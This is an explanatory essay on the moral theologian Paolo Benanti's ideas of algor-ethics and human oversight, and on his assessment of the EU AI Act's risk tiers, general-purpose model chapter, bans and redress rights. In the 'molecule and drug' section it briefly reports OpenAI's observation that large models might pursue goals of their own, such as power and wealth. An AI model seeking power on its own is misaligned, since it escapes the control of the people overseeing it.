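# Paolo Benanti's views on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

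## Benanti's starting point and what the AI Act does

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is a Franciscan friar and moral theologian who advises the Vatican on artificial intelligence. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Benanti has made few direct remarks on the Act, mostly in interviews and short newspaper pieces. They are easier to understand alongside two ideas he developed before the law was finalized: algor-ethics, his word for building moral limits into algorithms, and his view that people must keep control of decisions about people.

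Benanti left an engineering degree at Rome's Sapienza University, a year short of finishing, to join the Franciscans, according to a profile by the Associated Press. He later took a doctorate in moral theology, and he has taught at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome since 2008. He sat on the expert group that helped Italy's Ministry for Economic Development prepare a national AI strategy, and in January 2024 he became chair of an Italian government commission on AI and information, which advises on protecting journalism from disinformation. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed him to an advisory body of 39 AI experts, an appointment he discussed in Vatican media's *L'Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* (2023). None of these posts is with the European Union. Journalists usually call him the pope's AI adviser, but he told Steffan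 Heuer (2025), in *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, that "I'm only a consultant" and not someone who "whispers into the Pope's ear". The Holy See puts a specific question to its consultants, most of them professors, and they write documents in reply. In September 2026 *KI-Berater des Papstes*, from the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, still called him AI adviser to the pope, by then Leo XIV.

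### Algor-ethics

Benanti was using the word "algor-ethics" in public by May 2018, when he called for a universal language that would make moral value understandable to a machine in *Algor-Ethics*, a TEDx talk in Rome (Benanti, 2018). A person can perceive that an act is cruel or a rule unfair, but a computer perceives neither and works on numbers, so any "values" that steer its decisions are numerical, such as a weight or a score. A moral value can therefore change what a machine does only after somebody has turned it into a quantity or a rule that the machine can process. Algor-ethics is the name for this translation.

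Benanti described what algor-ethics would contain in *Artificial intelligence. Paolo Benanti*, an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR. Ethics has principles, evaluations and norms, and algor-ethics would need to express these as tables in the language of machines. With FBK Magazine, he discussed the example of a self-driving car that may have to sacrifice either its buyer or strangers in the street. Someone has to decide between them before the car is on the road. Benanti said Germany had answered that the passenger's life and the pedestrian's are worth the same, while the answer in the United States was less clear. The German answer is easy to put into machine terms because equal worth can become equal weight in a calculation.

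Most values are harder to express in numbers, and the one Benanti returns to most is doubt. He told SIR that he proposed building a kind of uncertainty into the machine, so that when it is unsure about a case, it stops and asks a person to validate the decision instead of answering only yes or no. In January 2024 he applied the idea to chatbots, telling Domenico Agasso (2024), of the newspaper *La Stampa*, that ChatGPT always gives an answer, and that its answers are sometimes hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false. He said a ChatGPT able to doubt its own answers would respect human nature far more.

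Doubt is a good example because engineers have some idea how to build it. Many systems already attach a probability to each output, and a designer can have the system refer any case below a set probability to a person. A program that sorts loan applications could settle the clear ones and send those near the line to a loan officer. But where to draw that line is a moral decision, and Benanti does not specify how to make it. The method also doesn't help when a system gives a wrong answer a high probability, as happens with many hallucinations.

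The other two values he gave Agasso are harder to calculate. He defined mercy as the capacity not to let the bad events on a person's record alone determine what happens to them. Equality matters, in his view, because the prejudices in AI's data would otherwise help divide society into classes. Mercy might be made calculable in some form, such as a credit score that drops an unpaid debt after some years, though someone would still have to choose the number of years. Benanti offered no formula for either value. Algor-ethics at this stage is a programme for research and design, with one fairly concrete mechanism.

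Benanti told Agasso that AI cannot receive a moral education because it is not a personal subject. Algorithms can only keep its numerical values within bounds, as a kind of ethical guardrail. The citizens who will use AI and set its limits need that education instead. He also distinguished ethics from law, citing the English judge Lord Moulton, for whom ethics covers whatever the law cannot enforce. On this view, a society needs decent conduct that no statute can supply. His example was the *Titanic*, where someone called for women and children to go first and people complied.

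He still cared about legislation. In the SIR interview, given shortly after the Italian ministry set up its expert group, he argued that nobody should write legal rules for AI without ethical principles and knowledge of the underlying technology. He wanted independent bodies to certify the use of these machines. He also asked whether algorithms should remain "black boxes", closed to inspection and protected by copyright, or become transparent "crystal" ones.

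Benanti's best-known practical effort is nonetheless voluntary. He helped start the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles from February 2020. Its first signatories included Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and representatives of the Italian government. *The urgency of an algorethics* (Benanti, 2023), a speech to Jewish, Muslim and Christian supporters of the Call, appeared with a list of the Call's principles for signatories: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy. The Call has no penalties or inspectors. Benanti told Heuer that it "isn't a normative framework" and that its promoters give no company a stamp of approval. He hopes companies will align their practice with the principles, for instance by sending their engineers to ethics classes. Lawyers call such texts soft law, as opposed to binding hard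 law.

### Ends, means and the human in the loop

Algor-ethics concerns how a machine behaves once it has a task. Benanti gives the machine no part in setting that task, and he explained why to Vatican media in December 2023 using the example of a cleaning robot. Its owner gives it the end of cleaning the house, and the robot adapts its means, running the vacuum, bumping into furniture, turning back and coping with the stairs. English speakers call this capacity "agency", which Benanti defined as the ability to adapt to circumstances in pursuit of a goal. Since the end does not justify the means, a machine that selects its own means needs broad ethical guardrails. The end must come from a human being because the robot has no consciousness with which to question itself or the world.

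People can choose badly, and he granted as much. A goal given without enough thought may lead to catastrophe even though no machine has a will of its own. To Agasso he mentioned the thought experiment of a machine that makes paper clips without ever stopping and ends by ruining the planet. (He credited it to the inventor Ray Kurzweil; it is usually attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

*The urgency of an algorethics* extends this idea beyond the single machine. Benanti wrote that an engineer's ethic that checks only the production process is not enough, because careful design does not make a weapon less dangerous. He compared technology to a car. Knowing that the brakes will stop it within a certain distance, or even seeing how they work, does not tell the driver where to go. He considered the destination the larger question, and held that religious traditions have something to contribute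 to it.

The line between ends and means is less firm at work than at home. A hospital that tells a scheduling system to shorten waiting times has chosen the end, but in choosing the means, the system decides which patients wait longer, and that decision is the one that matters to those patients. Someone would therefore have to be present when the system reaches its results, in addition to people being in charge of its goals.

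Benanti's term for this is the human in the loop, an engineers' phrase for a system that does not make a decision without a person taking part. He made it the title of a 2022 book, *Human in the loop. Decisioni umane e intelligenze artificiali*. He argues there that current systems find correlations in data that may not reflect any cause, and that a system that has learned an accidental correlation will keep applying it. Because the system lacks the understanding to detect the error and the capacity for moral reflection, people have to stay in the process and supply both. He also asks who paid for the data to be collected, for what purpose, and whether the people described in it agreed. Benanti worries that AI will become as invisible to its users as water is to fish, and he sees keeping it in view as a task for ethics.

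Part of the book is hard to reconcile with algor-ethics, which involves putting moral values in calculable form. Benanti discusses dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare, and concludes that such human decisions do not reduce easily to algorithmic models. He comes closest to reconciling this conclusion with algor-ethics in the doubting machine, a system that computes what it can and returns questions it cannot settle to a person.

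### The AI Act

The AI Act is hard law, enforced with fines. It binds the companies that develop AI systems, which it calls providers, and the organisations that use them in their work, which it calls deployers. It takes a risk-based approach, in which more dangerous uses of AI carry heavier duties. These duties depend mainly on how a system is used and much less on the technique behind it. The same language model carries hardly any obligations in a product that writes birthday greetings but a great many in one that ranks job applicants.

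The European Commission, which proposed the law, describes four levels of risk. Article 5 bans the practices at the highest level, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them unfairly as a result. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for an employer, are legal under strict conditions. The third level carries only transparency duties, so that a person who writes to a chatbot knows a machine is answering. The Act adds no new rules for the lowest level, which covers everything else, for instance spam filters. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU are at this level.

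Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, which include education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, make the system keep logs, and document how it works. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it.

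The four levels apply to AI systems, meaning finished applications. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that general-purpose AI models come under separate requirements. These models, such as GPT-4, can do many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Chapter V of the Act requires some transparency from all providers of these models and adds duties for models that could cause large-scale harm.

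The law took a little over three years to make. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Their negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, after three days of what the Council's *Artificial intelligence act* page calls "marathon" talks. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Euronews (2024). The remaining steps were formal. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, it was signed on 13 June, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. The Act entered into force twenty days later, on 1 August 2024.

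The Act imposed few duties when it entered into force. They apply in stages, and the timetable has changed once. The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) set 2 August 2026 as the general date and allowed a further year for AI inside regulated products. The general date held, and the transparency duties apply from that month. But an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. As of December 2026, a company that sells CV-sorting software in Europe therefore has another year before the strictest part of the Act applies to it.

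## From the Commission's proposal to ChatGPT, 2021 to 2023

Italian commentators began discussing the Commission's April 2021 proposal within days. By 1 May, *Intelligenza Artificiale, potenzialità e limiti del regolamento Ue* (Numerico, 2021) had described the proposal's four levels of risk and traced it back to the Commission's 2020 white paper. In the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, Benanti and the philosopher Sebastiano Maffettone published an essay on the language model GPT-3 in May and another on autonomous drones in June. Neither essay mentions the proposal, and no comment on it by Benanti from 2021 or 2022 is known.

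Benanti's vocabulary reached the debate. *Il draft di regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian legal commentary published by Giustizia Insieme, describes the draft as a choice to temper "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, with "algoretica", Italian for algor-ethics.

### Two essays from 2021

GPT-3 was a year old and little known outside the field when Benanti and Maffettone (2021) discussed it in *Intelligenza artificiale e la frontiera dei principi*. They stressed that it could draft a novel, a notary's deed, a tax return or computer code, while earlier programs did one task. To show what such a machine might do to an economy, they described a mechanical tomato harvester from California in the 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but only very large farms could afford it. The number of growers fell from over four thousand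 to fewer than six hundred, and counting only the savings would miss this change, which mattered most to the people who farmed there.

They expected language models to have a similar effect on office workers, and to make companies and their countries dependent on the American AI giants. They proposed "digital sustainability" as a test for choosing between policies. A good policy on digital technology should last, and it should protect the people whom digitalisation hurts most. They thought the two conditions might be connected, because people who lose out and get no protection may protest and bring the policy down. The test could guide a legislator, but the essay proposes no law and no duties for OpenAI or anyone else.

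The Commission's draft graded AI systems by their use, but GPT-3 had no single purpose. In their essay, Benanti and Maffettone had identified this feature, which would give legislators the most trouble two years later, but they discussed it only as a matter of economics and power.

The June essay, *I droni possono decidere da soli se e quando uccidere* (Benanti and Maffettone, 2021), comes closer to a demand for rules. It started from a United Nations experts' report on the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone used in Libya in 2020. According to the essay, the drone had killed soldiers while choosing its targets without a link to a human operator. Benanti and Maffettone reviewed the usual objections to drones, for instance that a war with few casualties on one's own side is easier to start, and concluded that every weapon system needs "meaningful human control", above all over how it selects and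 attacks targets. They said this constraint had both ethical and legal grounds.

The AI Act could not have supplied it, because the law does not apply to the military, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The essay's omission of the proposal is therefore easier to understand than the same omission in the essay on GPT-3. The essay does show that by June 2021 Benanti wanted at least one limit on AI to have legal force.

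### The molecule and the drug

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Legislators in Brussels, already well into their work on the draft, had not anticipated it. In Rome, the Chamber of Deputies opened an inquiry into how parliament might use AI and heard Benanti on 18 April 2023. According to the summary in the Chamber's *Utilizzare l'intelligenza artificiale a supporto del lavoro parlamentare* (2024), he explained that older machines followed instructions of the form "if this, then that", whereas artificial intelligences (he insisted on the plural) adapt to situations nobody defined in advance.

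Five days later *Corriere della Sera* printed Benanti's fullest statement of the period, an interview with Ottolina (2023). He compared language models with the early chemical industry. By his account, chemists moved from synthetic dyes to medicines at the end of the nineteenth century and discovered aspirin and heroin in the same week. Manufacturers sold heroin as a perfect medicine until people noticed that it caused dependence. Benanti feared that large language models had reached the same point, and that the cure for a few headaches might kill many people. In this comparison, the GPT model was the active molecule and ChatGPT was the drug in which OpenAI sold it. He said people should watch the molecule, meaning the industrial uses of the model.

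Benanti did not say so, but the comparison implies that a fault in the molecule would affect every medicine made from it, so withdrawing one product would leave the others on sale. He did guess at one such fault in AI models. OpenAI had reported signs that its large models might pursue goals of their own, such as power and wealth. Benanti suggested that this might be an unwanted by-product of the way training distils information from data, as dependence was an unwanted effect of heroin.

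He also objected that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, and joked that the company had become "ClosedAI". A private company is entitled to say that it cannot or will not explain its product. For Benanti, this raised the question of whether such a technology, now more in private than public hands, is compatible with a Western democracy. He called the question ethical, philosophical and political more than technical, and left it open.

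In April 2023, Ottolina asked Benanti what algor-ethics meant and why it mattered now. Benanti compared it to putting guardrails on a road to keep the car on it, but added that ethics is clearly not enough, because it is soft law. He said principles of hard law are needed too, and gave the highway code as an example. He also said that many developers in large companies were beginning to want algor-ethics, and that it could have great power there, as with companies that reduce their use of plastic. He therefore thought AI needed both voluntary ethics within companies and binding limits for everyone.

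Benanti's two comparisons suggest rather different laws. A highway code mostly governs how people use cars, while drug regulation concerns the substance itself and makes the manufacturer test it and answer for its effects. Someone who thinks the molecule needs watching would want the second kind of law at least as much as the first. Legislators in Brussels were then deciding whether to regulate the technology itself. Benanti did not discuss the difference between the two kinds of law, nor did he mention the EU's draft, which was by then two years old and less than two months from a vote in the European Parliament. The closest he came was to say that the technology runs very fast and the democratic process very slowly.

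### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's 2021 draft attached duties to uses of AI. The lawyer Genna (2024) recalls in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that it did not precisely address foundation models. Under the draft, a small firm that built a CV-sorting program on top of GPT-4 would have had to answer for the quality of the data and the risks of the system. The company that trained GPT-4 might have had no duties, even though only it knew what went into the model.

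Some lawyers were content to regulate finished products, while others wanted to cover the whole chain of production. Genna's article for the International Bar Association compares foundation models, on the second view, to wholesale components in telecommunications. The Council and Parliament both drafted amendments on general-purpose AI, which *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation* compares. Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 was the first full draft to take account of ChatGPT and its rivals. It defined foundation models and would have required their makers to look for risks, test the models and document them, so that a bias in a model could be caught before it reached the products built on it. Brando Benifei, the Italian member who steered the law through Parliament, recalls that the subject came up late. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (Benifei, 2025), he writes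 that people were by then using GPT-4 and image generators such as Midjourney in many settings, often with no information about how companies had trained them. He adds that the Council feared duties on such models would penalise European developers.

That fear nearly stopped the law in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal position paper against statutory rules for foundation models. The paper instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), and Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would have no system of sanctions. Briganti (2023) wrote in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* that Brussels had been preparing to celebrate but now faced a delay. A few days later, *Fortune* published Meyer (2023) under the headline *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*.

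Italian scientists protested against the position their government had joined. In *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bengio and colleagues (2023) argued that without rules at the source, small European firms would carry the whole burden of compliance for models they could not control. Voluntary codes that nobody can enforce are not enough, they wrote, as experience had amply shown. The signatories were mostly computer scientists, with some philosophers and lawyers. Benanti's name is not on the list, but this is little evidence that he disagreed, since many people who agreed with the letter will not have signed it.

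The negotiators settled the matter in December with a separate chapter and two tiers of duties. (Genna writes that doubts persisted until the member states' representatives approved the text on 2 February 2024.) The final Act drops the term "foundation model" and speaks only of general-purpose AI models. Every provider of such a model must:

- publish a summary of the content used to train it;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
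- give technical information to companies that build the model into their own products;
- give documentation to the authorities when they ask for it.

Models released under a free and open-source licence escape the last two duties, unless they belong to the upper tier.

The upper tier covers models that could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of business users. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Gstrein and colleagues find the general criteria vague and the computing threshold strangely exact. They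 suspect that the legislators at some point stopped weighing technical details and settled for whatever would let the authorities start investigating the largest models.

Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, but a company can estimate it before the model is finished. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Its power to fine began in August 2026, a year after providers' duties took effect.

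In Benanti's terms, the Act now regulates both the molecule and the drug. Its chapter on general-purpose models covers GPT, and its four levels of risk cover the products that contain it. Nothing suggests that anyone in Brussels had his interview in mind, and the parallel is only partial. A regulator must approve a medicine before it is sold, whereas the provider of a general-purpose model tests its own product and notifies the Commission if the model crosses the threshold. The industrial uses that worried him most fall mainly under the levels of risk, which leave many of them unregulated.

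### What Benanti said about the dispute

Benanti is not known to have commented on the November dispute or the chapter that came out of it, though he was speaking publicly about AI regulation at the time. On 4 November 2023, two weeks before the three governments' paper became public, he told Panettiere (2023) that laws should protect people from manipulation by machines. He said everyone now realised that such a powerful tool needed regulation, but nobody yet knew exactly how to do it. In an interview with Pisa (2023) just after the December deal, he mentioned ChatGPT only to say that Microsoft, which had built it into its products, would certainly want to comply with the European rules. His newspaper article on the adopted law, *L'AI Act dell'Unione europea è una cintura di sicurezza* (Benanti, 2024), does not discuss general-purpose models.

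His view can only be inferred. Because he says that soft law is not enough, it is a fairly strong inference that codes of conduct without sanctions would not satisfy him. There is also some evidence that he would support the transparency duties. On 18 January 2024 he described the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI over the text used to train ChatGPT to the parliamentary committee that oversees Italian public broadcasting (Commissione parlamentare vigilanza Rai, *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). He said that European and Italian law already answered part of the problem, but that it was difficult for an individual author to show that a violation had taken place. A published summary of training content would help a little with that difficulty. He did not make this connection himself, and he said at the same hearing that there was not yet a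 draft of the Act to look at.

Benanti's talk *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*, given shortly before the European elections of June 2024, complicates the inference. He said that the Act does not target a specific technology, only the effect that a family of technologies can have on people's fundamental rights. He added that it does not cover industrial AI, and that anyone who expects it to regulate industry has picked the wrong tool. This is a reasonable account of the four levels of risk, but it leaves out the chapter on general-purpose models, which singles out a kind of technology and even measures it by the number of operations used in training. A year after telling *Corriere*'s readers to watch the molecule, Benanti described the law as though it dealt only with the drug. Perhaps he was simplifying for an audience of journalists, or perhaps the chapter mattered less to him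 than his comparison suggests.

### Does talk of ethics serve the companies?

Daniela Tafani, a philosopher at the University of Pisa, would distrust this vocabulary. In Tafani (2023), *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e cattura culturale*, a set of slides from July 2023, she argues that large technology companies fund research on AI ethics much as tobacco and oil companies once funded convenient science, to make self-regulation look plausible and avoid legal regulation of their products. Harms such as discrimination in hiring already violate legal rights, so she asks why anyone should treat them as a problem of ethics. In her view, a system that causes such harms is defective, like a washing machine that floods the house at every wash, and programming it for fairness is not an adequate remedy.

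Tafani does not name Benanti, and her main charge fits the three governments' paper of November 2023 better than it fits him. He had said in April that ethics was insufficient and that binding law was necessary, so he was not arguing for self-regulation. The charge applies more strongly to the Rome Call, which technology companies signed and nobody enforces. His hope that developers will come to want algor-ethics also depends on companies' goodwill, and Tafani argues that companies give up little by showing such goodwill and benefit commercially from it.

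The Act kept the idea of a code but backed it with binding duties. The code of practice for general-purpose models, completed in 2025, is voluntary, and providers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI joined, and Meta refused, according to Casonato (2025), in *AI Act*. Meta still has to obey the law, whereas a company that declines to sign the Rome Call has no such underlying obligation. Benanti had asked for this arrangement of soft law backed by hard law, and it meets much of Tafani's complaint.

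Two of Tafani's other arguments are harder for Benanti to answer. She doubts that anyone can translate morality into computation, because that would require a widely shared ethics without real dilemmas and a machine with something like human understanding. Algor-ethics depends at least partly on such a translation, and calling for binding rules doesn't make it easier. Tafani also criticizes the demand for new laws. She argues that when companies say AI is too new for existing laws to cover, legislators write a new statute for each technology and always act too late, while the products stay on the market. She prefers the approach of the American regulators who announced in 2023 that existing law contains no exemption for AI. The highway code is open to this objection because it is a special law for a new machine.

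Benanti's remarks on copyright are the start of a reply. Existing law applied to the training of ChatGPT, but authors who could not see the training data had little chance of enforcing their rights. New disclosure duties can make those rights enforceable, and much of the lower tier of the general-purpose chapter works this way.

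## His verdict on the agreed law, December 2023 to March 2024

Benanti made his two fullest statements on the AI Act in an interview with the newspaper *La Repubblica*, just after negotiators reached their agreement in December 2023, and in an article in the Catholic daily *Avvenire* on 15 March 2024, two days after Parliament's vote. Both are warmly favourable. The law's final wording was not yet public when he gave the interview, but he could have read the full text by March.

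### The interview after the December deal

Benanti was in New York for a meeting of the UN advisory body when he spoke to Pisa. (A Portuguese translation dates the interview to 10 October 2023, but the questions refer to the December negotiations, and Vatican media reported on 12 December that the UN body had just met.) He said Europeans should be happy, because the Act protects them. Pisa objected that strict rules might stifle innovation and leave Europe less competitive than the United States. Benanti replied that Europeans cannot let a product into their market without first assessing its possible risks, and that he accepted that some technology might arrive late as a result.

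He thought Europe's long tradition of rights had given the negotiators some common ground from the start. He said that things Europeans take for granted do not exist at the United Nations. Three days of talks seemed short to him, given the economic interests at stake.

Benanti most liked that the Act lets citizens seek redress, for example over the handling of their biometric data, such as images of their faces. He explained his concern about faces with the example of a hotel. A guest has to show a document at the desk, but the identity still belongs to the guest. If every camera can read an identity from a face, it is no longer clear who owns that identity. He called it good news that nobody in Europe would be able to collect people's faces.

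Pisa brought up the bans on emotion recognition and social scoring, and Benanti explained the danger behind each. Some evolutionary psychologists regard love, fear and anger as a kind of biological software that pushes people towards certain actions. On that theory, an AI could learn to read people as biological machines, and Benanti feared that it could then manipulate them while they were barely aware of it. He said social networks were already very good at social scoring. He recalled Cambridge Analytica, the firm that improperly obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and said newer tools could handle far more intimate data.

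### Dignity as a threshold

In the *Avvenire* article, Benanti gives the moral argument behind this approval. He responds to the objection that "human dignity" is an empty formula, useless because anyone can fill it with any philosophy or religion. A friar who praises a secular law has particular reason to answer this. He grants that the concept owes a great deal to the Gospel, but says that it neither comes from Christianity alone nor depends on Christianity's continuing influence. Classical philosophy, Christian ethics and European humanism all contributed to it, and they influenced one another without merging into a single idea. He therefore regards dignity as a common inheritance of the modern world.

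This leads to his main claim that human rights put dignity into practice and that people have them before any state exists to grant them. Benanti therefore treats dignity as a threshold below which human coexistence must not fall again, however much else changes. He cites the twentieth century, when totalitarian regimes stopped treating dignity as a foundation of common life, with bloody results. He argues that respect for dignity gives democracies their moral legitimacy and distinguishes them from such regimes, and that the idea has outlived the particular motives that supported it in each period. In his view, the Act reaffirms dignity by putting the person at the centre, at a time when people have to say again what is specifically human about them. He thanked Brando Benifei and the other members of the European Parliament for this.

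The history is good evidence that dignity does not belong to one religion. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the concept is empty, because traditions can share a word and still disagree about cases. They do not settle, for instance, whether an employer who uses software to read the moods of call-centre staff violates their dignity or just manages them badly. Legislators have to decide such questions, and the EU did so in Article 5's bans.

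The law gives Benanti's reading some support here. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the banned practices violate fundamental rights and EU values by their nature. It cites a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble that puts respect for human dignity first among those values. The bans also work as a threshold, because no safeguard, paperwork or consent makes a banned practice lawful, as the online guide *Chapter II* points out. A breach can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

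### The highway code

Benanti ended the article with a reply to people who think regulation is the enemy of development and markets. In April 2023 he had used the highway code as an example of hard law, and now he used it to argue that binding rules can make people freer. When people built machines faster than themselves, he wrote, they adopted a highway code to prevent deaths, and it did not kill the car market. Guardrails, driving licences and number plates left drivers free to go where they wanted with less danger. The AI Act protects the life and freedom of Europeans in the same way. (The seat belt in the headline does not appear in the article itself.)

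The comparison with a highway code works against the general claim that regulation harms markets, since few people would want to drive on roads without rules. It cannot show that the AI Act is a good set of rules. A highway code also depends on drivers knowing what it requires, which is easy when a speed limit is posted on a sign. Three weeks before Benanti's article, *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA* by Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024) agreed that AI needs some regulation but called the Act long, tortuous and extremely hard to interpret. They thought it looked more like a law that leaves the detailed rules to others.

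### The bans he described and the bans in the Act

The article lists four bans and mentions one exception. The table compares these descriptions, and his remark to *La Repubblica* about faces, with Article 5. Its account of the law is based largely on the summary by Smuha and Yeung (2025) in *The European Union's AI Act*.

| Practice | Benanti's description | What Article 5 bans | What stays legal |
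|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Banned | Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Predictions that also use other evidence, as high-risk systems; forecasts about places |
| Emotion recognition | Banned in schools and workplaces | The same, except for medical or safety reasons | Use elsewhere, for example in shops, as a high-risk system |
| Social scoring | Banned | Scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Other scoring, such as credit scores, as high-risk systems |
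| Collecting faces | Impossible in Europe | Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Face databases built in other ways, within data protection law |
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned, except to prevent serious crime | Use in public places | With prior authorisation: searches for victims, prevention of a specific and imminent threat, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes |

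The Act as adopted had eight bans. Benanti did not mention the bans on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, or on using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation. (The Digital Omnibus added further bans, which Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, dates to 2 December 2026.)

For a short newspaper article, the list is reasonably accurate. It is more precise on emotion recognition than Pisa's question in December, which had implied a complete ban. Benanti had not corrected that implication. "Predictive policing" is too broad, since much of what goes by that name remains legal. The exception he gives for facial recognition is too narrow, because police may also use it to find someone they suspect of a past crime.

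This second difference bears on his worry about cameras. Smuha and Yeung warn that the exceptions let governments fit public places with suitable cameras and switch on the recognition function when a permitted case arises. They expect its use to spread from there. Italy has already prepared for such cases with a government decree that provides for real-time biometric recognition, with a 15-day limit and a requirement to seek authorisation (Ruffilli 2026, *Lo Stato deve dotarsi di tecnologie*).

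The *Avvenire* list also leaves out manipulation, although Article 5 begins with it and Benanti had written about it in *La Stampa* two months earlier. In that article, Benanti (2024) distinguished manipulation from persuasion, which changes what people think. Manipulation gets them to act in a certain way at once and may leave their opinions unchanged. His example came from Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, where the men's toilets cost almost twice as much to clean as the women's. He doubted that a written notice would have helped, but a picture of a fly inside each urinal brought the costs nearly level. He said AI systems produce such immediate behaviour, including purchases, and he wanted people to start defining and measuring digital manipulation.

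The definition in Article 5 is narrow. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The systems must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The fly would be legal even if an AI had drawn it. A shopping app that nudges users into buying shoes they don't need would probably be legal too, but an app that pushes a gambler deep into debt might not be. Benanti was thinking of a more diffuse harm, the gradual loss of the trust on which a democratic society depends. That can happen without any one person suffering much, so the ban leaves out much of what concerned him.

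### Redress under Articles 85 and 86

The Act gives individuals two rights, and the Italian lawyer Enrico Pelino finds both narrow. Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the national authority that supervises products on the market. The authority must take the complaint into account. But Pelino (2024), in *Fiducia nelle istituzioni*, points out that the Act sets no deadline for a reply and does not entitle the person to learn the outcome. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, provides for both.

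Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. If an employer rejects a job applicant on the basis of a CV-sorting program, the applicant may ask the employer for a clear and meaningful account of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. As the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, this right covers only decisions that rely on a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly serious effects, and it applies only where no other EU law grants it. Pelino adds that the Act has no provision on going to court or damages. The drafters assumed that people could use other laws for this, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170*.

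Benanti gave biometric data as an example. If a company scrapes a woman's photograph from a social network for a facial recognition database, the Act bans the practice and she can complain under Article 85. Article 86 doesn't apply, because nobody has used a listed high-risk system to make a decision about her. For compensation, she will probably have to rely on the GDPR, so much of the redress he praised comes from an older law.

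He still had a reason to single it out in December 2023. The Commission's original proposal gave no rights to people affected by AI systems, as Smuha and Yeung note, and it was Parliament that pressed for remedies. Parliament had also wanted a right to challenge the supervisory authority's decisions in court, but Pelino found that the final text omitted it.

### Product safety and dignity

Benanti credits the Act with reaffirming human dignity, and in the same article describes it as centred on consumer safety. Smuha and Yeung doubt that a law of this kind can do much for fundamental rights. The Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and its method comes from the rules for products such as toys and lifts. A company that makes a listed high-risk system usually checks its own compliance, without needing a public authority's approval first. It decides whether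 the remaining risk is "acceptable", signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The company may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk, in which case most of the duties do not apply.

Smuha and Yeung support their doubts with evidence from other products. One comparison found that over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent checks. This is suggestive at best, because recall figures depend partly on how hard authorities look for faults. Smuha and Yeung also cite the French company PIP, which sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone to about 40,000 women in France alone, although the implants carried the CE mark. An outside certifier audited PIP's quality system but did not have to inspect the implants.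 The case is therefore evidence against checking only paperwork, whoever does it, and Smuha and Yeung say that compliance checks under the Act are mostly of this kind.

They also object that rights cannot be measured the way physical hazards can. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy, but no similar test can show how far a program that helps to assess asylum claims interferes with an applicant's rights, because that depends on the right and the circumstances. Yet the technical standards that companies are likely to follow must contain "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods", and most of the people who write them are engineers.

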